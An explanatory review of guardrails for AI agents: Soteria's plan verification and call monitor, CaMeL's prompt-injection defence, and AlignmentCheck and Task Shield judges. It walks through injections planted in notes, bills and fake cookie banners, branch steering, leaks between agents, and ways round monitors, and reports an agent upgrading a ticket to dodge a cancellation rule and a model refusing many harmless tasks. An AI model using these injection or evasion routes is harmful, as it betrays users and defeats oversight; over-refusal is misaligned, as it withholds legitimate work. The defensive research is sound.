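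A faulty plan can be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction or validation phase from the plan, success generally fell further than when they removed the whole plan, although part of that drop occurred because one model, DeepSeek-R1, began producing malformed tool calls. Even the full plan sometimes did harm. It required agents to write a test that reproduces the bug, and sometimes they wrote a wrong test and then kept changing the code without ever passing it. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug, possibly because they had seen the solution in training. An orchestrator that strictly enforced the plan would have kept those agents stuck.

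## Proving a plan correct before it runs: Soteria

Enforcing a plan makes more sense if a program has first proved that the plan breaks no rules. The proof requires both the plan and the rules to be in a formal language, and translating them from ordinary English is a large part of the difficulty.

Classical planning programs have worked from formal descriptions for decades. Many use PDDL, the planning domain definition language, which divides a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one and what each one changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that provably reaches the goal. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote only the problem file, from a description in English. A human expert supplied the domain file, and a classical planner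 did the planning. This approach solved 90% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, compared with at most 30% for GPT-4 planning by itself.

LLM+P solved none of a set of floor-painting problems because GPT-4 left out facts, such as which tiles were next to each other, and the planner could find no plan. That sort of mistake is easy to notice, but if GPT-4 had written the wrong goal, the planner would have returned a provably correct plan for it. Dantas and colleagues report one benchmark on which only 24.8–34.2% of LLM translations into PDDL had the right meaning. Later systems repair the PDDL files in a loop until a validator accepts the plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 21 specialised agents, most of them for repairs. But the validator tests the plan against the current files, so it can't detect that the files misstate what the user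 wanted.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) relies on the user to catch such errors. GPT-4 translates the user's rules into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, and the user confirms each rule. A model checker, which searches every state of a plan for violations, then tests GPT-4's plan, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts. The user's check is weak because the user confirms an English retranslation and never sees the formula. One published template turns "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" into a formula that uses the operator F, meaning "at some point in the future". A plan that puts the party on Thursday would satisfy it. The VeriPlan study measured how good the plans seemed to 12 participants, which would not reveal an error like this.

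Other researchers checked each action as it came instead of checking the plan. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) places a program between the user and the model that applies rules to the conversation and can run safety checks. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) introduces a rule language for agents. The orchestrator evaluates the relevant rules before it runs an action. In tests on autonomous vehicles, the rules prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) attaches to an agent a contract of preconditions, conditions that must stay true, governance policies and recovery steps. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that the contract's guarantee is probabilistic. A monitor of this kind can refuse a bad call, but by then the agent may have taken steps that leave it no permitted way to finish.

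*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves properties of an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool, then monitors the calls.

### Two rules about airline tickets

Soteria uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract covers a single call. It has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result, so a payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A policy specification covers the relation between calls. One of the paper's examples is that an agent must check that no flight on a reservation has been flown before it cancels the reservation:

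∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation comes after a call c′ to the tool No-Flown that had the same reservation ID and returned "true". The symbol ≺ means "came before".

The other example is that a refund must derive from the reservation:

∀c: Refund-Resv. ∃c′: Get-Resv. c′.r ⇝ c.amount ∧ c.rid = c′.rid

Here the agent must have looked up the same reservation, and the arrow ⇝ means that the refund amount depends on the result of the lookup. This stops an agent from inventing a figure, though it doesn't establish that the figure is right. When Soteria checks a plan, it also puts the same tag on the results of all lookups. A plan could therefore look up two reservations and refund the cheaper one at the price of the dearer one without failing this check. (The refund rule is only an illustration, and He and colleagues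 did not use it in their tests.)

An LLM drafts the formulas from the company's policy document and the tool definitions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each benchmark.

### A cancellation plan without the flown-flight check

The planner is an LLM that writes its plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, which is a graph of states joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one call, and a guard, a condition on the data collected so far, determines whether the agent may take it. He and colleagues give this plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123", under a simplified policy that allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking:

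1. LOOKUP. Call Get-Resv to fetch the reservation, then go to CHECK_AGE.
2. CHECK_AGE. Call Hours-Diff to compute hrs, the hours since booking, then go to CHECK_RULES.
3. CHECK_RULES. If hrs ≤ 24, go to DO_CANCEL. Otherwise go to NOT_PERMITTED.
4. DO_CANCEL. Call Cancel-Resv, then go to DONE.

DONE is an accepting state, meaning the agent has completed the task, and NOT_PERMITTED is a halting state. The plan contains no call to No-Flown, but it reads sensibly and a busy reviewer might well approve it.

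To find the omission, the verifier follows every path through the graph and keeps a record used only in the proof. The record has a step counter, a log of calls to each tool that the rules mention, and a note of which results contributed to each variable. On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no call to No-Flown. The rule requires that call before the cancellation, so the proof fails. Dafny, the automated program verifier that Soteria uses, reports the failure, and the planner receives a message naming the broken rule. In the main experiments, the planner had up to eight retries. The corrected plan has an extra state, CHECK_FLOWN, straight after the lookup. No tool has run at this stage, so the mistake has used some tokens but has not cancelled a ticket.

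### The three proofs

All the proofs depend on what the verifier knows at each state s, a condition written Σ(s). For a transition from s to s′ with guard g, the verifier computes

Σ(s→s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

where δ adds whatever the action establishes. For a tool call, that is the tool's postcondition. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their conditions with "or". In the cancellation plan, Σ(CHECK_RULES) consists of the postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff, and Σ(DO_CANCEL) adds hrs ≤ 24. The verifier then tries to prove three properties:

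- Tool contracts. For every call to a tool a with arguments v, Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v), where P is the tool's precondition. Σ(DO_CANCEL) must therefore imply the precondition of Cancel-Resv.
- Progress. The agent must be able to reach every state, and at every state short of the end at least one guard must hold: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The guards hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24 cover every case. If the planner had written hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a ticket booked exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, and the verifier would reject the plan.
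- Policy compliance. Every policy rule must hold at the end of every path, whether the path ends in an accepting or a halting state.

Progress guarantees only that the agent always has a next step until it stops. A plan that looked up the reservation and then refused every request would satisfy all three properties as stated. The verifier also rejects any plan with a cycle in its graph, because it has to work through the states in a fixed order.

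Long plans are hard to get past these checks, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. The verifier proves each sub-plan against its own contract once, and the planner can then call it like a tool. For "Cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner writes a short parent plan that joins two sub-plans. When the verifier checks the parent plan, it proves that each sub-plan's precondition holds and assumes its postcondition, without examining the sub-plan's steps.

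With the library, the median plan by GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks shrank from 11 states to 8. The planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything in one piece. However, the parent's proof can use only what the contracts state. For example, a cap on total refunds across several procedures would be provable only if each sub-plan's contract included the amount refunded.

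### When the monitor blocks a call

The executor, also an LLM, receives the verified plan as a flowchart that gets shorter as results come in. Because agents often depart from their plans, a monitor checks each call before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the execution trace so far and evaluates the rules on the extended trace.

Suppose the executor fetches the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor blocks the call and returns a message that No-Flown must come first. Following the remaining steps in the flowchart, the executor calls No-Flown, gets "true" and repeats the cancellation, which the monitor now allows. These checks take negligible time compared with the model's running time, because the monitor only compares entries in the trace and runs no theorem prover. After each call, Soteria also checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the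 result violates the postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on a false contract.

Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the executor can make only the calls that the plan allows at its current state. The strict mode guarantees more than Planning-as-Routing does, but it blocks a harmless lookup during the cancellation if the user has also asked about a second reservation. He et al. evaluated Soteria in the looser mode.

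### Rules about what must happen later

The flown-flight rule is a safety rule, one that forbids something. A single call can break it, and refusing that call keeps it intact. A liveness rule requires something to happen eventually. One of Soteria's rules for file work is that an agent must read back every file it writes:

∀c: write_file. ∃c′: read_file. c ≺ c′ ∧ c′.path = c.path

Just after the agent writes the file, this formula is false, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Blocking calls also can't make the agent read the file. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives unfinished runs one of three values (IDLE, ACTIVE or FAIL) instead of pass or fail. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks before each call that the agent could still continue compliantly afterward. This keeps the agent out of dead ends but doesn't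 make it continue compliantly.

Soteria proves that every path to an accepting state in the plan includes the read, and it checks for unmet obligations when the task ends. He and colleagues claim that the monitor guarantees conformance whether or not the plan was fully verified. That claim seems too strong for liveness rules. An orchestrator can refuse to let an agent finish, but an agent that reaches its step limit (100 in these tests) right after writing a file has still broken the rule. He and colleagues present Soteria's handling of liveness as an advantage over NeMo Guardrails, which judges one call at a time. The advantage over AgentSpec is less clear, since VentureBeat's *New approach to agent reliability AgentSpec forces agents to follow rules* reports that AgentSpec can also intervene when the agent completes its task.

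### Results on 207 tasks

The evaluation used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-calling jobs. The Toolathlon tasks involved files, documents and a terminal. The rule sets contained 24 formulas for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each tested with Soteria and with four baselines. One baseline only put the policy in the model's prompt. The other three added NeMo Guardrails (set up so that an LLM judge reviewed every call), AgentSpec or Agent Behavioral Contracts.

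Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, so its conformance was 100%, compared with 93% for the best baseline result. "Success" in the table below means the agent completed the task without breaking any rules.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed, no guardrail | Success, no guardrail | Success, best baseline | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
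| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 → $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 → $0.43 |

Most of the retail gain comes from getting the agent to act. Without a guardrail, Opus made the expected change to the customer's order in 57% of the tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human, in one case after 11 calls had given it everything it needed for the exchange. Soteria's plan specified which call to make. An unverified plan might have helped nearly as much, but He and colleagues did not test that on the retail tasks.

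Dialogues are expensive with Soteria because the planner writes a new plan after each turn. GPT-5.4-mini's cost per airline task rose from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Opus cost less on these tasks with Soteria than without it.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so there's no clear evidence that Soteria completes more tasks than a rule monitor alone with this model and fewer retries. Its conformance was still clearly higher, at 100% against 91.2%.

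On Toolathlon, the conclusion that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" doesn't hold for every model. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without violations. Haiku's completed tasks fell from seven to four. Which result is better depends on how much the broken rules matter. Most violations were failures to check a file or directory before or after writing, and someone who only needs a correct file may prefer 13 completed tasks to eight. But the same rule set also bans commands that wipe whole directories, and few people would accept such a command in exchange for more completed tasks.

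### Where the 100% comes from

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan gave 74% conformance. Verification raised this to 80%, adding sub-plans did not change it, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. The success rate rose from 44% to 46% with verification, 50% with sub-plans and 60% with the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification raised conformance from 54% to 56% and did not change the success rate.

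Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, so most of the remaining violations probably came from the executor not following the plan. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a verified plan, which would have shown how much the plan helps an agent recover from a blocked call. The closest substitute for that test is AgentSpec, with the same rules translated into its format. It reached 84% conformance and 50% success in the single-attempt tests, though it's unclear why eight violations got past it.

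The 100% is also partly true by design. The monitor blocks any call that would break a safety rule, and the score is based on violations of those same rules. The result shows that the monitor worked as intended across 207 tasks and that agents could still finish many of them, but not that the agents followed the airline's policy. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones. This was sensible, but it means the rules were improved using the same tasks on which they were tested. In a better test, people who had never seen the formulas would read the runs and mark breaches of the written policy.

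### Errors in translating policy into logic

Such readers might find some breaches, because a few of the published formulas are looser than the policy they encode. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight's status be "cancelled" or "delayed", so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay without breaking either rule. A longer version of the cancellation plan lets insured passengers cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the formula checks just for insurance.

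Soteria may also fail to block one of the paper's own examples of misbehaviour. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. Without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. It received full marks on the benchmark. He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and point out that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent called No-Flown. But none of the 24 airline formulas appears to forbid upgrading a ticket in order to cancel it. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, call No-Flown and cancel, with perfect conformance. As with the three laptop orders, the agent would get around the rule through a series of calls that are each allowed.

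A formula can also be too strict. The flown-flight rule requires a call to a specific tool, so an agent that established the same fact another way would break the rule.

### What the proof covers

Soteria's proof covers tool calls, not the model's reasoning, and it holds only if the rules and the tool contracts are correct. A plan can leave a decision to the model. In one example, the model selects flights from search results. The verifier assumes that the selected flights have enough seats, and the orchestrator checks this after the model answers. The run would still conform to the rules if an advertisement in the search results led the model to choose the most expensive flight.

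Ignoring the reasoning has a practical advantage. Soteria needs only a plan in its own language and a view of the tool calls, so a model-agnostic orchestrator could use it, and the tests covered models from three companies. In the laptop case, the company could write a rule that a second order to the same supplier needs a manager's approval first:

∀c₁, c₂: Order. (c₁ ≺ c₂ ∧ c₁.supplier = c₂.supplier) ⇒ ∃a: Approve. a ≺ c₂

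With this rule, Soteria would reject a plan for three unapproved orders before any money moved, whatever the model's reason for splitting the purchase. If the company had only written a rule limiting each order to $10,000, Soteria would prove the same plan compliant.

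## Fixing the plan before outside data is read: CaMeL

Soteria checks what a plan does, regardless of what influenced the model that wrote it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead limits what can influence that model. The model finishes the plan before the agent opens any file, email or web page, so a prompt injection in one of them cannot change the plan.

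CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM pattern", which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts:

- The planner is an LLM that reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted data.
- The extractor is an LLM that reads untrusted text and returns values from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
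- The interpreter is an ordinary program. It runs the planner's code, makes the tool calls and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
- The policies are Python functions. Before a call goes out, the interpreter gives the relevant policy the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and the policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

### One request, with an injection in the notes

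Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to Bob. His address is in Monday's meeting notes." Somebody has added a line to the notes telling AI assistants to forward every file in the drive to an outside address. The planner, which has not seen the notes, writes something like this:

```
notes = read_file("monday-notes")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
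```

1. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the text of the notes, tagged with its source.
2. It passes the notes to the extractor and asks for an email address. The extractor reads the injection and may even be fooled by it, but all it can do is return a value. That value goes into "address" and inherits the tag of the notes.
3. The interpreter fetches the budget. Its tag lists the people who may read it.
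4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs the email policy. Suppose the policy lets a private document go only to people who may already read it. If the extractor returned Bob's address and Bob is on the list, the email goes out. If it returned the outside address, the interpreter refuses the call.

The program has no line that forwards other files, so the injected instruction cannot make it forward them, however the attacker words it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The control flow, meaning which tools are called and in what order, can follow only paths that the planner wrote from the user's request and other trusted information. The tags and policies are needed because an attacker can still influence the data flow, meaning the values passed to those calls.

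CaMeL has an advantage over filters that look for suspicious text because it never has to recognise an injection. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite injections over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. The rewritten injections succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every standard injection on GPT-4o-mini. Ma, Li and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, and they consider it immune to rewording as long as its policies are correct.

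### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can supply a false value for a field that the program was going to fill anyway. If the line in the notes gives Carol's address as Bob's, and Carol is allowed to read the budget, the policy allows the email and it goes to Carol instead of Bob.

The same trick is more serious with payments. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The attacker's version of the bill states that the payment destination has been updated and gives a new account number. It contains nothing that looks like a command to an assistant, and an agent protected by PIGuard paid it. With CaMeL, the forged bill would leave the program unchanged, so only the payment policy could stop the transfer. A policy that accepts only account numbers typed by the user would do so, but it would also refuse every honest bill whose account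 number is in the file. The tag records where a number came from, which doesn't settle whether the number is right. (Soteria's value-flow rules have the same weakness.)

Outside data can also determine which branch of the program runs. Suppose the purchasing agent's planner writes a branch that splits the order of 24 laptops into batches if the supplier limits order size. A false limit of eight on the supplier's page would then produce three $8,000 orders. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. The attacker only selects among steps the planner already wrote. CaMeL's policies check each call separately, so a $10,000 limit per order would let all three through. CaMeL also wouldn't stop the planner from splitting the order without an attacker's influence, because it treats the planner's program as legitimate.

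*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an incoming email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable stays "no" and keeps its trusted tag, although anyone who reads it can learn that the email lacks the word. CaMeL also retries after a failure, and a series of failures that depend on the policies can leak information. Unlike the forged bill, these look like implementation faults that can be repaired.

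### Results on AgentDojo

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tools, 97 harmless user tasks and 35 attack goals. The benchmark plants injections in the data that the agent reads, then scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation found almost no successful attacks while task completion stayed high. Later tests confirm the security result but mostly find a larger drop in task completion.

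Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the widest range of models. They used a version of AgentDojo in which a lead agent passes subtasks to specialised agents, each with its own CaMeL. Without CaMeL, dividing the work this way changed each model's completion rate by at most about five percentage points. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the figures show the effect of fixing the program alone.

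| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL → CaMeL | Attacks successful, no CaMeL → CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

Fable 5's figures are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because the benchmark resembles an attack. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

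GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while the two strongest models lost much less. The strongest models also had the least to gain, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show immunity. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and adaptive attackers in a large public competition broke every frontier model included. The reason to use CaMeL with a model like GPT-5.5 is that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model continuing to resist attacks.

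Policies can also block harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. CaMeL and their extension of it blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks, where the problem with legitimate bills is most likely to arise.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a lower completion figure for CaMeL. An adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let four attacks through. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, but Ma and colleagues used the original implementation and policies, and CaMeL still reduced completion more than any other defence on four of their five models.

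CaMeL also used more tokens than any other defence compared in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). With GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. CaMeL's planner can't write the calls for these items because it hasn't read the list. The extractor can read the list, but if it could choose the calls, whoever edited the list would control the agent. Any agent that has to take instructions from a document is vulnerable in this way unless something else establishes which documents to trust.

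Less extreme versions of the problem are common. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the CaMeL agents' failed tasks to fixing the program too early. An ordinary agent can add a call after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the planner anticipated. Some of these failures went unnoticed. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, agents sometimes received data about a similar machine or period instead of the one requested, and the program continued.

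AgentDojo understates the problem because, by Li, Wen and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require it. These tasks cover shopping, GitHub and everyday activities, and each contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. CaMeL was among the defences whose completion rates dropped severely on AgentDyn.

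Ma and colleagues relay that every model tested completed zero tasks and that zero attacks succeeded. An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so the security score is meaningless here. Fixed plans may not be the only cause of these zeros. Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive new policies for each group of tasks, and missing or unsuitable policies could also stop an agent from finishing anything.

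### Writing the detours in advance

Computer-use agents seem especially unsuited to a fixed program because they work from screenshots and normally choose each click or keystroke after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write many branches in advance. Each section of the program uses a vision model to describe the screen and an isolated model to check whether the description meets an expected condition, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", then branches on the yes-or-no answer. The planner gets standard instructions for handling cookie banners and other routine obstacles.

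The resulting programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run. The branching programs solved 35 of 60 test tasks within three attempts, while a version without this method solved 11.

The paper reports up to 19% better performance for small open-source models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Judging by its counts, the undefended agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. With CaMeL, the same agent solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. So the improvement comes from the extra attempts, and on a single attempt the agent did slightly worse with CaMeL.

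The loss was larger with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 109 tasks that the undefended agent had solved within its 15-step limit, the CaMeL version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The claim that CaMeL retains "up to 57%" of performance comes from the second figure. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that results over several attempts are an upper bound, because achieving them in real use would require a way to identify the successful run. The failed runs would also have to be harmless.

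Token use was 1.88 times that of the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a related system whose planner writes one step at a time without seeing the tool results. The adapted version solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times the tokens, because it sends the planner the whole history at every step.

Branch steering is harder to prevent in this setting. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program contained a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. A policy can't easily forbid this, because the call is only a click at certain coordinates, and the same call could close a banner or delete a file. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which caught some fake notices but missed others. Asking an independent model to confirm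 each click raised token use to 6.57 times the original, and advertisements with altered pixels still got through.

### Injections that pass from one agent to another

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents pass work to each other in ordinary text. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent queried the database, which contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The injection changed neither this agent's program nor the lead agent's. But the lead agent's program pasted the summary, including the injection, into its message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that included an additional email.

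The applicants' data leaked even though every agent had followed its own program. The few successful attacks against CaMeL in the table above all worked this way.

The remedy is to split each message into instructions and data. The instructions go to the receiving planner and must not depend on any tool result. The data travels separately, with its tags, and stays hidden from the planner. The sender's interpreter enforces this. No attack in the tests succeeded after the change, but completion fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1. Both sides must support the split. An agent rented from another company that accepts only a text message cannot receive the data separately.

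### Swapping models, and writing the policies

CaMeL suits a model-agnostic orchestrator because it needs only the program the planner writes and the values the extractor returns, not either model's weights or reasoning text. Peters-Gill and colleagues used it with models from three companies. The planner and the extractor can be different models. Foerster and colleagues suggest having a commercial model write the program while an open-source model on the user's machine reads the private data.

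An orchestrator can switch planners without losing the control-flow guarantee, but the completion rate will change. Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 desktop tasks. The best, GPT-5, solved 12, and weaker planners left out fallback branches. The developer also has to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process that output without ever reading it.

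Someone who knows the tools and the organisation's rules, usually whoever deploys the agent, has to write the policies. This takes substantial work even for a benchmark. For AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL policies for tools that change something, and another 46 functions whose output needs tags.

Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks some of these rules before the program runs. Like Soteria, it examines every path through the plan, in this case with a model checker. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 policies. The others depend on facts known only at runtime, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about whole runs, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens.

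When a program fails the check, the planner receives the offending path and tries again. One of CaMeLoT's example rules allows a message to go only to a recipient from a trusted source. A similar rule for email would reject the budget program above, because Bob's address comes from the meeting notes. The planner could repair the program only if it had a trusted place to look up the address, such as a company directory. Otherwise the user would have to type it in.

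## Judging each step against the user's goal: AlignmentCheck and Task Shield

Soteria and CaMeL both need someone to write rules before the agent starts, but many requests come with none. If a user asks for a five-day beach trip under $2,000, no policy document lists the websites the agent may visit while planning it. An LLM judge can instead use the request itself as the standard and decide at each step whether the agent is still working on it.

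Meta's AlignmentCheck judges each step an agent takes against the user's goal. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of the open-source security toolkit of the same name. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production but still labels AlignmentCheck experimental. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes Task Shield, an earlier academic system that applies a slightly different test and responds less severely when a step fails.

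### AlignmentCheck: is this action part of the task?

AlignmentCheck gives its judge three inputs:

- the user's original request;
- the trace, which here means the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, cut to a fixed length;
- the selected action, meaning the newest call with its arguments and any reasoning that came with it.

It leaves out the results of tool calls, because a prompt injection in them could mislead the judge as well as the agent.

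The judge must decide whether the selected action pursues a goal the user didn't set. If the user wants a meeting with David, checking David's calendar passes and tidying the user's files first does not. The standard is lenient. An action related to the request passes even if it isn't directly aligned with it, and in doubtful cases the judge should assume that nothing is wrong. The prompt also tells it to consider only the selected action, "not the entire trace". (Chennabasappa and colleagues write elsewhere that AlignmentCheck reasons over the entire trace, but the prompt uses the trace only as background.)

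The judge returns an observation, a short argument and a conclusion of true or false, and LlamaFirewall halts the agent if the conclusion is "true". In one published run, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The judge passed the first visit, then flagged a visit to a third site that the user hadn't mentioned. The two verdicts took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. This agent's messages contained no reasoning text, so the judge worked from the tool calls alone, as it would have to in many model-agnostic orchestrators. Reasoning text should help when it is available, since agents often say why they are acting, for example that a website told them to make a transfer.

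### Task Shield: does this contribute to the goal?

Task Shield keeps a list of the user's tasks. An LLM extracts every instruction from each user message, including nested ones, and rewrites questions as instructions. It also extracts instructions from the agent's messages and from tool results. An LLM judge then scores each of these instructions, and each proposed tool call, from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each task. An instruction or call e passes if its scores add up to more than zero:

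Σ ContributesTo(e, t) > 0, summed over every user task t

If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score because it is a reasonable attempt. If the user asked for an email to Alice, sending one to Bob scores 0.

When a call fails the check, Task Shield blocks it, sends the agent an explanation of the problem and a reminder of the user's tasks, and lets the agent try again. If a tool result contains a suspicious instruction, the agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

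Any score above zero is enough for an instruction to pass. The prompt includes a sample answer that gives 0.5 to an instruction described as "unnecessary or unrelated to achieving the primary task", which is enough to pass. The written criteria call for a 0 in such cases, so the judge receives conflicting guidance.

### Results on AgentDojo, and newer attacks

Both teams used AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used to test CaMeL. PromptGuard 2, in the second row, is a small classifier in LlamaFirewall that flags wording typical of attempts to override a model's instructions.

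| Defence (judge model) | Agent | Attacks successful | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck (Llama 4 Maverick) | Ten models, recorded runs | 17.6% → 2.9% | 47.7% → 43.1% |
| AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2 | Ten models, recorded runs | 17.6% → 1.75% | 47.7% → 42.7% |
| Task Shield (GPT-4o) | GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
| Task Shield (GPT-4o-mini) | GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 68.0% → 68.0% |

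The two systems' figures aren't comparable. Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on live agents, running each task once. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted an attack as stopped if the judge raised a flag at any point. Even a flag raised after the agent had sent money to an attacker would count, so AlignmentCheck may do worse in live use. Chennabasappa and colleagues also claim stronger protection than CaMeL offers, which is hard to reconcile with CaMeL's near-zero attack success rate on the same benchmark.

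Task Shield also raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%, because an agent that isn't hijacked can continue the user's task. The small gain without attacks may come from the reminders. A much simpler defence that repeats the user's request raised completion without attacks to 84.5%, but 27.8% of attacks still succeeded.

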